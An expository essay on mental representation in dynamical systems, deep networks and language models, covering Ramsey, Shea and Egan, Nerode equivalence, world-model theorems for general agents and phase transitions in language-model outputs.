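Later researchers looked for information inside similar agents. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2013), in *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, evolved agents to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. They measured representation as

R = I(E; M | S)

where E is the state of the environment, M the agent's internal state and S the state of its sensors. R is the information that the internal state carries about the environment beyond what the sensors carry at that moment. If the internal state depends only on the current sensor readings, R is zero, however closely the sensors track the block. R rose over the generations as the agents got better at the task.

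In *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents*, Beer and Paul Williams (2015) analysed a single agent using both information theory and dynamical analysis. The agent had to compare the size of a falling object with that of an earlier one, so something had to preserve the first size until the second object arrived. The two analyses were complementary. Information theory showed how information about the sizes flowed through the system and combined into a decision, and dynamical analysis showed the geometry of the paths that led to the same decision.

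Zednik (2011) argues more generally that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms, and that researchers may be able to look for representations in those mechanisms. A high R is not quite enough to show that an agent has a representation, because R does not measure whether the agent uses the information. R rises alongside performance, which suggests that the agent does use it, but only an intervention on the internal state could show whether this is so.

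### Existence and usefulness

Chemero's anti-representationalism is about how to explain behaviour, not about what exists, so it can hold even if governors and evolved agents contain representations. On a common philosophical definition, a representation sits between a part that produces it and a part that consumes it, and its function is to fit the consumer's behaviour to the environment. The governor's arms meet this definition, as will a great many internal states that guide behaviour.

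He doubted whether the description adds anything once the equations are available. Someone with the governor's equations can already predict what will happen if the balls get heavier or a belt connects the spindle to the wrong engine. Adding that the arm angle represents speed will not improve those predictions.

*Representation 3*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Chemero's preferred method, which is to observe large-scale patterns of behaviour, look for collective variables and control parameters, and then find the simplest mathematical function that accounts for the behaviour. His main example is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger movements, in which he sees no likely candidate for a state that carries information between the animal and the world. He is right about the model, but it leaves out the nervous system, so it would contain no such candidate whatever the nervous system was like.

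The doubt about usefulness is harder to dismiss, and it has to be settled case by case. The doubt is convincing for the governor because we have its equations. Nobody has comparable equations for a whole person or a large language model. Representational descriptions might also help researchers find those equations, even if the descriptions become dispensable afterwards. Not all dynamical researchers are committed to a theory of what minds are. Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, report that Beer endorses dynamical methods but has doubts about the hypothesis that cognitive systems are dynamical systems.

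### Things that are absent, abstract or merely possible

In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio objected that examples like the governor and Herbert leave out the tasks for which people most need representations. A governor is always connected to its engine, and Herbert could always sense the can it was about to grasp. Clark and Toribio described two kinds of "representation-hungry" problem. Some involve things that are absent, non-existent or counterfactual, such as planning next year's holiday or working out what would have happened if the train had been late. Others require responding to a property shared by things that don't look alike. For example, the valuable objects in a room might be a stamp, a violin and a signed letter, and no simple sensor responds to exactly those.

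Clark and Toribio argue that behaviour can depend on something out of reach only if an internal state stands in for it. They could therefore accept everything Brooks and van Gelder said about their machines and still deny that it extends to human thought.

In *A Non-Representational Approach to Imagined Action*, van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager (2002) gave people rods that got steadily longer or shorter from trial to trial, and asked whether they could reach a distant object with each one. The participants had to judge an action they were not performing. Their answers depended on earlier trials as well as on the rod's length, which agreed with a dynamical model with two stable states, similar to the model of finger movements. The researchers concluded that such judgements need not depend on representations.

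This is a success for the dynamical approach on a task of the disputed kind, but a small one. The rod and the object were present, and only the action was missing. The model predicts when an answer will change from yes to no, but it does not explain how somebody holding a rod can tell how far it would reach.

Another reply concerns the future. Stepp and Turvey (2010), in *On Strong Anticipation*, drew attention to systems that run ahead of whatever drives them, without making an explicit prediction. Let one system follow dx/dt = f(x), and couple a second one to it by

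dy/dt = f(y) + k(x − y_τ)

where k is the strength of the coupling and y_τ is the value that y had a time τ ago. Suppose that y is already ahead of x by exactly τ. Then y_τ equals x, the last term vanishes, and y stays ahead. For suitable values of k and τ, y also returns to this lead after a disturbance. So a system can match the future state of another through nothing more than delayed feedback. But the same function f appears in both equations. The second system anticipates the first because it shares its dynamics, and many people would call that having a model of it.

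A more radical reply places representations outside the head. Symons (2001), in *Explanation, Representation and the Dynamical Hypothesis*, accepts that psychology needs representational language, but suggests treating linguistic and representational structures as targets towards which individual brains develop, without locating them in those brains. On a view like this, a person plans next year's holiday with skills acquired from a public language, calendars and maps. This is plausible as far as it goes, since most people do plan with a calendar, but it leaves open what happens in someone who shuts her eyes and thinks about the beach. Neither side has a detailed enough account of that to settle the dispute.

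### Ramsey, Shea and Egan

Much of this argument depends on what a state must do to count as a representation. Under the demanding test William Ramsey proposed in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), a state must recognisably do the job of representing. Responding reliably to something and causing something else is not enough. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the cartridge, but it does not represent the finger. Ramsey thought that many of the "representations" in neuroscience were relays of this kind. The governor's arms also appear to be a relay.

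A map does pass this test. Suppose a toy car steers through an S-bend because a pin attached to its steering follows an S-shaped groove in a card inside the car. The car gets round the bend because the groove matches the shape of the road, and it would crash if the card had a different groove. Its success depends on the resemblance between an internal structure and the world.

Nicholas Shea's theory, from *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is more inclusive. Internal states represent if they stand in an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation or correspondence, and interact in internal processes, in the service of some task or function. For a behaviour to have a function, natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the system's own survival must have stabilised it because of its results. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and the habit persisted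 because those things were usually nutritious, so a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. Shea applies the same scheme to simple cases in which the state never operates apart from its immediate cause. The governor is a borderline case on this theory, because its arms carry useful information but one arm angle moving one valve is hardly an internal process.

Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), is less interested in finding the relation that gives a state its content. A theory of vision might specify a mechanism that computes a mathematical function of the light on the retina and responds where the intensity changes sharply. Scientists say that the mechanism represents edges because, in our surroundings, sharp changes usually come from edges. In a world where they came from shadows, the same mechanism would compute the same function, but scientists there would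 call it a shadow detector. For Egan, the computation belongs to the theory proper, and the talk of edges is a gloss that connects the theory to what we wanted to understand, which is how an animal sees its surroundings.

Richmond's related proposal, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, is that representational language lets scientists use one domain as a model of another. Researchers who study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, describe its gears in terms of the sun and moon, which helps them work out how the gears must be connected. They can do this without first settling whether a gear represents the moon in any philosophically rigorous sense.

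These accounts require different evidence. On Ramsey's account, a researcher must find out what role a state plays inside the system. On Shea's, she must also know how the system came to behave as it does. On Egan's, there is no further fact about content to discover once she has described the computation and the environment.

### Do deep networks pass Ramsey's test?

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that learned systems do have internal representations. His main example is a network that learns to name the objects in photographs. Its early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers combine these into more complex ones, such as floppy ears and dogs' faces. Visible things are made of parts, which are made of smaller parts, and Poldrack argues that the network succeeds because its layers match this structure. The toy car's groove works in the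 same way on a much smaller scale. The activity of such networks also predicts the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual system, where early layers match early brain regions and late layers match later ones.

Poldrack adds that these networks can misrepresent. A network can classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for a person to notice. A sceptic might say that the internal state involved never meant "gibbon" and just responds to both gibbons and doctored pandas. Poldrack answers that we know the network was trained to minimise errors in classifying objects, and by that measure calling a panda a gibbon is an error.

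Another of Poldrack's arguments is weaker. Many philosophers expect a representation to be able to work in the absence of the thing it represents, and Poldrack cites experiments in which researchers stimulated a mouse's visual cortex and the mouse behaved as if it had seen something. But lifting a governor's arms by hand also closes the valve, even though the engine has not sped up, so almost any relay would meet this requirement if outside interference counts.

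Poldrack goes further and claims that anything that behaves intelligently in the world must contain representations. With 256 shades of grey, there are 256 possible one-pixel images and 65,536 possible two-pixel images, and a photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels. No system could memorise the right response to every possible image, so it has to use regularities in the world, such as the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves three pixels down.

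The arithmetic rules out a giant lookup table, but it does not show that the regularities must take the form of states that stand for things. Networks of this type apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so some of their ability to recognise a cat that has moved comes from their architecture, and no particular activation has to stand for the fact that cats can move. The image network's layered features are better evidence for representations than the general argument. Poldrack also treats usefulness as a separate matter, and says that dynamical approaches have given more insight into the motor system.

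### Language models and the world behind the text

The image network at least receives light patterns that came from cats, but a text-only language model has no such contact. Nearly everything it produces text about is absent in Clark and Toribio's sense, although words about it are present.

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* describes two difficulties in applying existing theories of representation to these networks. Most theories require states that have causal and informational relations to the world, but these networks learn from texts and photographs that people have made. Most also give a central place to natural selection, which never acted on these networks. Indirect relations and a substitute for selection may be enough. If they are not, a language model might represent only how certain groups of people represent the world.

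The lack of natural selection matters less on Shea's theory, because learning from feedback can also give a system functions. Whether training a network counts as learning in the right sense is open to dispute, but it does stabilise some outputs over others because of their results. Dependence on text is the bigger problem. A historian has beliefs about Julius Caesar even though she knows him only through what others have written and made, but she learned what men and knives are by encountering them.

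In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) considers a way round this that relies on structural correspondence rather than causal contact. A structural correspondence is a mapping that preserves relations. For example, a model's internal states for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" correspond to the colours if they differ from one another in roughly the way the colours do. Researchers have found such correspondences for colours, places and dates.

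Correspondences between a system's internal relations and relations in the world don't by themselves show that the system represents anything, because such correspondences are very common. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams, drawing on Shea, therefore also requires that later processing be sensitive to the internal relations, and that the system's success at its task depend on how well those relations match the world.

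For a language model, the second requirement is difficult to meet because there is always a rival explanation. Colour words are also statistically related to one another in text. If those relations resemble the relations between the colours, a model that tracked only the words would correspond to the colours as a side effect.

The model's task also matters. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that continues to name Warsaw fails if its task is to give the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks that training determines which task a model has. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, true or not. Many models are then trained further on human ratings of how helpful and honest their answers are, which favours true answers partly because they are true. The task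 of a model with this further training involves facts about Poland.

Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two explanations, using cases where word statistics do not match the facts. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". An experimenter could adjust a model's internal states to match either the real capitals or the word statistics, and see which change improves its performance more. Researchers have already made models' answers about cities worse by disturbing internal states that correspond to the cities' locations, but they did not compare this with disturbing states that correspond to word statistics. For now, structural correspondence makes it possible for a text-only model to represent Warsaw, but does not show that any model does.

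### Readings without representations

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, think that the search for representations starts from a mistaken assumption. An engineer who builds a symbol-manipulating computer decides what each symbol stands for. Nobody does this for the intermediate states of a neural network, and its patterns of activation do not break down neatly into interpretable steps. Beckmann and colleagues say that people who nevertheless find symbols there have taken them from a philosophical theory of mind.

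Engineers point out that the activations of one network are often useful as input to another. Those who deny that networks have representations reply that these activations are representations for the scientist, who picked them out and put them to use, but not for the network, which did neither.

This argument works well against the idea that each internal state is a symbol for one thing in the world. It works less well against Ramsey or Shea, who do not require symbols or an engineer to assign them. Their theories are about how later layers of a network depend on earlier ones, and that dependence exists whether or not a scientist studies it. But Beckmann and colleagues are right that an engineer's success in reusing activations does not establish what the original network used them for.

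A different objection concerns what it means to be right or wrong. According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can challenge and that one may have to defend with reasons. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this to language models. When a model produces the sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", people decide whether it is correct, rely on it, and answer for the consequences, while the model takes on no commitment. Fenoglio adds that better performance could not change this, because it depends on the model's position in a social practice, not on its abilities. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

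If all content depended on the practice of giving and asking for reasons, there would be no point in looking for it among a model's activations. But rats do not give or ask for reasons either, and neuroscientists have explained a good deal about how they find their way by treating certain brain cells as representing places. Brandom's standard fits assertions, for which somebody can be held to account, but it is much less clear that it applies to the internal states that guide behaviour. Fenoglio accepts that models may have working, if unreliable, access to some of their own internal states, but he regards this as a causal fact that gives them no standing in the practice. A language model could therefore fail his test for making a claim about Warsaw and still contain a state that, in Shea's sense, represents the city.

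## What does behaviour alone reveal about a system's internal states?

Behaviour can sometimes show that a system must have an internal state. If the system responds differently to the same input depending on what happened earlier, something must have retained information about the earlier events. In some cases behaviour also shows how much information the system must retain, or what information about its surroundings its choices depend on. Whether an internal state represents anything is harder to settle, because theories of representation disagree about what a state must do to represent something.

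### Which histories a device must tell apart

A lamp with one button is lit after an odd number of presses and dark after an even number. If one person presses the button three times and another presses the button on an identical lamp five times, the two lamps will behave the same way under any further sequence of presses applied to both. If the second person presses four times instead, one lamp is lit and the other is dark.

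In the late 1950s the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode made this idea precise. Two histories u and v are Nerode-equivalent if every continuation w leads to the same behaviour after both:

u ~ v if and only if f(uw) = f(vw) for every w

Here f gives the behaviour that follows a history, and uw means u followed by w. The lamp's histories fall into two classes, odd and even.

Suppose the mechanism handles one press at a time and keeps nothing from the past except its current internal state. If it were in the same state after three presses as after four, it would behave the same way from then on, but it doesn't. It therefore needs at least one internal state for each class. The lamp has two classes and needs one bit of memory. A lamp that lights on every third press has three, and needs log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A device that checks whether the brackets in a text balance must track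 how many are still open. That number has no upper limit, so no finite memory is enough for every text.

The argument applies only to devices that work step by step. A machine with every press recorded on a paper tape can recount them each time it responds, without storing the answer in between. Language models are more like this machine, because they compute each new piece of text from all the earlier text that fits in their input. In practice they usually store intermediate results to save computation, but they could recompute them. The lamp's behaviour therefore proves that the mechanism can distinguish odd from even when it responds, but not that a bit inside it has stored the distinction since the last press.

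The definition also covers every possible continuation, but a tester can try only some of them. A single continuation that makes the lamps behave differently proves that two histories are not equivalent. Failing to find one proves much less, since a lamp may have a fault that appears only after the thousandth press. If the tester knows that the device has at most N internal states, trying every continuation of up to N − 1 presses is enough to determine whether two histories are equivalent, but N is too large for this to help with a large neural network.

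### Predictive states and causal states

Many systems behave partly at random. If the lamp lights with probability 0.9 after an odd number of presses and 0.2 after an even number, a single trial is no longer enough to tell the two cases apart. There are still two classes of history, but two histories now count as equivalent if every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other.

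Computational mechanics, which studies how processes store and use information, calls these classes causal states, although the definition is really about prediction. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, apply the idea to an agent that sends actions to an environment and receives observations from it. Two histories h and h′ lead to the same causal state of the environment if

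Pr(future observations | future actions, h) = Pr(future observations | future actions, h′)

for every series of future actions. The causal state keeps everything in the history that helps with this prediction, and nothing else.

Predictive state representations, a technique from reinforcement learning, describe a history by the answers to a set of tests about what happens next. One test for the lamp might be how likely it is to be lit and then dark if someone presses twice more. Engineers usually pick a small number of core tests. Baltieri and colleagues point out that histories with the same answers to all possible tests are in the same causal state. These states come from what an observer could record, so nobody has to guess at hidden variables first.

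The same definition can also be reversed to predict an agent's actions from the observations it receives. This version gives different classes and bears on what the agent must remember. Baltieri and colleagues show how much the two versions can differ, using an environment that contains a hidden coin. One action tosses the coin and another leaves it as it is. After each action the agent gets an unreliable reading of which side is up. If the readings are right 90 per cent of the time, the probability of heads is 0.9 after one reading of heads, 0.988 after two in a row and 0.9986 after three. Each further reading changes the prediction, so the environment has infinitely many causal states.

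Suppose the coin is connected to a controller that tosses it, leaves it alone for one or two turns, and tosses it again. Three memory states are enough to predict the controller's behaviour. Because it never leaves the coin alone for more than two turns in a row, only a few different probabilities arise, and a finite model also describes the controller and coin together. A network trained on records of the pair could predict their behaviour perfectly, but it might have no basis for predicting what the coin would do if someone left it alone for ten turns.

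### Format, location and meaning

Behaviour shows that the lamp must keep odd and even apart, but not how it does so. The obvious design is a single switch that changes position with every press. Another design uses two switches and changes them alternately, so that the lamp is lit whenever their positions differ. Over four presses the positions run

00 → 10 → 11 → 01 → 00

Each switch is up after one odd number of presses and one even number in every cycle, so an engineer who examined only one switch could not tell whether the number of presses was odd or even, although the lamp depends entirely on this. The design also has four internal states, when two would produce the same behaviour. Nerode's classes give the minimum number of states, but a real device may have any number of extra states whose differences never affect its behaviour.

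Behaviour also doesn't show how much of a task is done by the controller and how much by the body or environment. The machine with the paper tape has its memory outside it. A walking robot's springy legs may do something that another robot's controller has to compute. In *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, Langer and Ay (2022) simulated small agents that had to drive round a racetrack without touching the walls. Agents that had to learn how the track responded to their movements at first combined a lot of information in their controllers. The successful ones combined less as they learned to exploit the interaction between body and track. So even in one agent, the amount of internal processing behind good driving can vary.

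The lamp's bit carries information about how many presses there have been, and the lamp uses it. That would satisfy Bechtel's standard for a representation but probably not Ramsey's, and observing more presses would not settle which standard is right.

### When the internals add nothing

Nerode's definition gives the least that a system must keep track of. A researcher who wants a behavioural law has the opposite worry, that the system keeps track of something the law leaves out. Let B_t be the system's behaviour at time t and X_t its internal state. The behaviour screens off the internal state if

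P(B_{t+1} | B_t, X_t) = P(B_{t+1} | B_t)

whenever the combination on the left can occur. Somebody who knows the present behaviour then gains nothing, for predicting the next behaviour, by also learning the internal state.

Suppose an agent has three hidden states. In states 1 and 2 it explores, and in state 3 it exploits what it has found. If states 1 and 2 each move to state 3 with probability 0.2, an exploring agent will start to exploit with probability 0.2, whichever of the two states it is in and however often it moves between them. Only state 3 produces exploiting, so that behaviour already identifies the state. A law with two behaviours and two probabilities therefore describes the agent's behaviour completely, even though it merges two states that may be quite different inside.

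Suppose instead that state 2 moves to state 3 with probability 0.8, while state 1 still does so with probability 0.2. If an exploring agent is equally likely to be in either state, it will start to exploit half the time. A law that gives this probability as 0.5 is right on average but wrong on every occasion, since the real chance is always 0.2 or 0.8. Knowing the hidden state gives about 0.28 bits of information about the next step. The law will also fail if something makes the agent start in state 1 more often, even if the transition probabilities stay the same.

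A longer record of behaviour recovers some of this information. Suppose the agent begins exploring in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and does not move between them. If it is still exploring after several steps, it is probably in state 1.

| Steps spent exploring so far | Chance of exploiting next |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.21 |

A better behavioural law would therefore include the time spent exploring. It would still miss something at the first step, when there is no earlier exploring to take into account. By contrast, in a deterministic device with a known starting state, such as the first lamp, the complete input history fixes the internal state, so the history always screens off the internals. But a complete history can be extremely long, and the hope behind behaviour-level explanation is that a few variables will be enough.

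The question comes up in any science that describes things on a large scale. In *Software in the Natural World* (2024), Fernando Rosas and colleagues study coarse-grainings, descriptions that lump many microscopic states together. They call a large-scale process informationally closed if knowing the microscopic details doesn't improve predictions of its future made from its own past. They pair this with causal closure, a condition about interventions. Their model is software, because a programmer can work out what a program will do next without knowing the voltages on the chip. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell apply a related standard to language models. They connect emergence with finding a few effective variables that can replace the high-dimensional mechanism, which requires much more than a sudden rise in a test score.

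Unless a law already predicts behaviour perfectly, observing more behaviour cannot show that the law screens off the internal states. Showing this requires measuring those states and checking that they do not improve the predictions. Even then, the result covers only the conditions tested. In the first version of the example, states 1 and 2 are interchangeable while the agent is left alone, but damage to the part that produces state 2 could make them lead to different behaviour.

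### The good regulator theorem

Some theorems are meant to show that a system that performs well must have a model of the world. The best known comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, whose title became a slogan.

On cold days, a greenhouse might reach 20 degrees with its heater on and 12 with it off. On mild days, it would reach 28 with the heater on and 20 with it off. Conant and Ashby measured the quality of regulation by the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A regulator that heats on every cold day and on no mild day keeps the temperature at exactly 20, so the entropy is zero. A regulator that leaves the heater off on a few cold days does worse.

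In this example, the best regulator takes one fixed action for each kind of weather. According to *General agents contain world models*, roughly all the theorem proves is that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises entropy must have a deterministic policy like this one. Conant and Ashby then interpreted this mapping from conditions to actions as a model of the system.

But the mapping from conditions to responses can be constant. If the greenhouse is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees in any weather with the heater off, the best regulator never turns the heater on. Its policy is deterministic and contains no information about the weather. Entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a greenhouse at a steady 45 degrees scores as well as one at a steady 20. The theorem does show something about efficient control, but a fixed response to each condition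 is much less than "must be a model" implies.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

A recent theorem uses a much stronger notion of success and reaches a stronger conclusion. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) sets out to prove that any agent able to achieve many different multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The paper also circulates as *General agents contain world models*.

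A world model here is a set of estimates, with a limit on their error, of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities do not change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent always sees the current state, and its policy is deterministic.

Each goal consists of sub-goals, which each require a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may require several sub-goals in order, and may offer a choice between such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

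The agent does not have to be perfect. For a tolerance δ between 0 and 1, its policy π must satisfy

P(π achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability any policy could reach)

for every goal of depth up to n. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this robot must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose that an investigator wants to know the probability p that a stiff door opens when the robot pushes it. She gives the robot this goal: either turn left, then push the door on ten separate occasions and have it open at most k times, or turn right, then do the same and have it open more than k times. The robot's first turn reveals which option it has taken. She repeats the question with different values of k. If p is 0.7, the best achievable chances are:

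| k | Opens at most k times (turn left) | Opens more than k times (turn right) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect robot turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The switch comes at seven out of ten, so the investigator estimates p at about 0.7 without having seen the door or watched the robot push it.

A less competent robot gives a blurrier answer. With δ = 0.5 it can take the worse option as long as its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It might then switch at 6, 7 or 8, but no earlier or later. More attempts narrow the range. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, because the first turn is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two. In general, the estimate P̂ satisfies

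|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For the door, the error is at most about 0.20 at a depth of n = 21 with δ = 0.5, and at most about 0.02 at a depth of 2,001 with the same δ. At the greater depth, we could estimate p to within about 0.14 even from the behaviour of a robot that achieves only 1 per cent of the best possible success rate.

For rare events, the error in an estimate can be larger than the probability itself. If the true probability is 0.001, a perfect agent with a goal depth of 201 could give an estimate that is off by about 0.003. A capable agent therefore need not have learned every unlikely transition, as *General agents contain world models* acknowledges.

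The paper also tests a simplified version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With questions of depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.066 for those that had learned from 10,000. At depth 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents, but the procedure still worked. However, the agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover an existing model from an agent's choices. It cannot show that agents built without a model acquire one.

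### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem needs goals that take several steps. Myopic agents pursue only goals that their next action can achieve, and *General agents contain world models* also proves that even an optimal myopic agent's policy gives no bound on any individual transition probability.

To act optimally, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired next state. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is optimal there, including the one the investigator observed, whatever the shared probability of a given transition. Since she cannot rule out this environment, she cannot rule out any value of that probability from 0 to 1.

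The policy does contain some information, though. If an optimal robot pushes the door rather than pulling it, then pushing must be at least as likely as pulling to open the door. The investigator gets a ranking of actions, which is not enough to simulate the environment.

Most agents fall somewhere between these extremes. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, a post that explains a related paper, considers an agent that is optimal for a single reward, such as a mouse that only wants cheese. Its authors assume that the observer starts with no idea what the environment is like and then learns which deterministic policy is optimal. Each possible policy is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments, so the observer gains

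(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

bits. With 20 states and 5 actions, that comes to about 46 bits. The environment itself has 1,900 independent probabilities, and specifying even one of them exactly can take infinitely many bits. The result holds for almost any reward that depends on the state, and the authors regard it as "a long way from demonstrating" that the agent has a world model. The theorem about general agents gets so much more out of a policy because it has the agent's answers to a great many different goals.

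### In what sense does the agent contain a model?

The procedure calculates probabilities from what the agent's policy would do for various goals, without examining the agent's internals. So the theorem proves that the policy determines a model of the environment, but not that the agent has a separate internal model and consults it before acting.

An agent could pass the procedure's tests with a table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. If each question involves a thousand attempts, there are about a thousand values of k to ask about for each probability, so a table of roughly two million entries could hold every correct first move. Another 400 entries would cover the moves needed to return to the relevant state after each attempt. The agent would then do as well as possible on every goal the proof uses, and the investigator could reconstruct the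 environment from its choices, even though the agent would never predict anything.

For each transition, the answers in the table are "right" up to some value of k and "left" after that, so a smaller table could store only the point where they switch. Dividing that number by the number of attempts gives an estimate of the transition probability. The compressed table is therefore a list of estimates of the environment's probabilities, which is what the theorem calls a world model. I think this is the best argument for the word "contain", because a learned system with limited memory is under pressure to compress. But compression is an extra assumption, and even the compressed agent only compares two numbers when it chooses a first move.

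*General agents contain world models* proves that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy. It concedes that this doesn't establish whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows about its environment in any deeper sense. But it still concludes that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, so a general agent can't be trained without learning how the world works. It also argues that the network's activations must encode the model, since the policy is a function of them.

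The claim about learning follows from the theorem, given its assumptions. It does not rule out training an agent without an explicit model, but such training can succeed only if the agent picks up the same information some other way. The claim about activations is less secure. On any one occasion, the activations only have to determine the next action. The investigator recovers the probabilities by combining the answers to many questions, so they may be spread across the network's weights and never appear together while it runs. The theorem does not establish that the agent has a "world model" in the stricter sense of an internal structure that tracks the environment and guides the system's outputs. Under the definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), even some networks that engineers call world models need not contain one.

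Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin between left and right every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also proves that simpler questions are enough, such as whether the agent would rather aim for three successes in a row or one failure.

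His other extension covers agents that cannot fully see what state they are in. It holds even if every state looks the same, because the goals have no time limit. If the goal involves pushing a particular door, the agent can wander at random after its first move and will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. Only the first choice has to be right, and that takes some arithmetic with one probability. The agent may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state, and that it might fail if slow success counted for less. Real tasks usually have deadlines, so the theorem's goals are a poor guide to what everyday competence requires.

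None of this shows that an agent must remember anything, because in the original theorem the agent can always see the current state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses memory with an argument close to Nerode's. It considers agents that bet on what will happen after various actions, and requires only that they do well on average. Suppose an agent has to bet on the unreliable lamp, which lights with probability 0.9 after an odd number of presses and 0.2 after an even number. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it must place the same bet in both, and it will often lose. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, confusing the two cases would barely increase its losses. The paper proves that when enough of the bets have a clear right answer, an agent with low average losses must have a memory that distinguishes the histories that call for different bets. This result about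 internal states applies even to imperfect agents, but it doesn't determine what form the memory takes.

Another approach is to examine an agent's internal values as well as its behaviour. Many reinforcement-learning agents compute Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Richens and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents trained on a sufficiently rich set of rewards encode a unique and accurate world model in these values, and gives a method for decoding it. In one test, the agent controlled a simulated arm and had trained only on reaching positions. A new policy trained entirely inside the decoded model was close to optimal at goals involving velocity. This is better evidence than the earlier experiment because nobody had given the agent a model. However, the evidence comes partly from the agent's internal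 values, and a researcher's ability to decode and use the model doesn't show that the agent itself uses it.

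## What behavioural laws have been found for the text that language models produce?

A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities are outputs, so a researcher can measure how the model's behaviour depends on the prompt or the settings without examining its activations.

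It is less clear what she should measure. Relative phase distinguishes two patterns of finger movement, but texts can differ in length, topic, grammar, truth and many other properties, and no single number obviously distinguishes them.

### Finding transitions without an order parameter

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, look for transitions by comparing a model's full output distributions under different conditions, so they don't have to choose an order parameter. They pick a control parameter, such as a number in the prompt, and run the model at evenly spaced values of it. For each point between two neighbouring values, they average the output distributions at the L values just below it, do the same for the L values just above it, and calculate the distance between the two averages. A peak in this distance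 marks a possible transition.

One such distance is total variation:

D(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the text x under the two distributions, and the sum runs over every possible text. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

Suppose the prompt is "T is larger than 42. True or False?", with a whole number in place of T, and the model can answer only "True" or "False". It answers "True" 5 per cent of the time for numbers up to 42 and 90 per cent of the time for larger ones. The distance between its answers for 42 and 43 is ½(|0.05 − 0.90| + |0.95 − 0.10|) = 0.85. If L is 3, the distance falls away from that peak like this:

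| Dividing point | "True", three values below | "True", three values above | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42/43 | 5% | 90% | 0.85 |
| 43/44 | 33% | 90% | 0.57 |
| 44/45 | 62% | 90% | 0.28 |
| 45/46 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Real models have too many possible replies to sum over, even when replies are only ten tokens long. Arnold and colleagues therefore sampled about 10,000 replies at each value and estimated the distance from the probabilities the model assigned to them. Most of their graphs show a related measure that reflects how well an ideal classifier could tell which side of the dividing point a reply came from. In the example, this measure would peak at 0.72.

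Two models trained to follow instructions, versions of Mistral and Llama 3, showed a clear peak around 42. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, showed no peak. The researchers concluded that the instruction-trained models seem able to put whole numbers in order. The peak alone does not establish this, because a model that got every answer backwards would produce the same peak. The lack of a peak also does not show that base models cannot order numbers, since they might continue the prompt with something other than an answer. The method is good at finding where behaviour changes, but someone has to read the replies to find out what changed.

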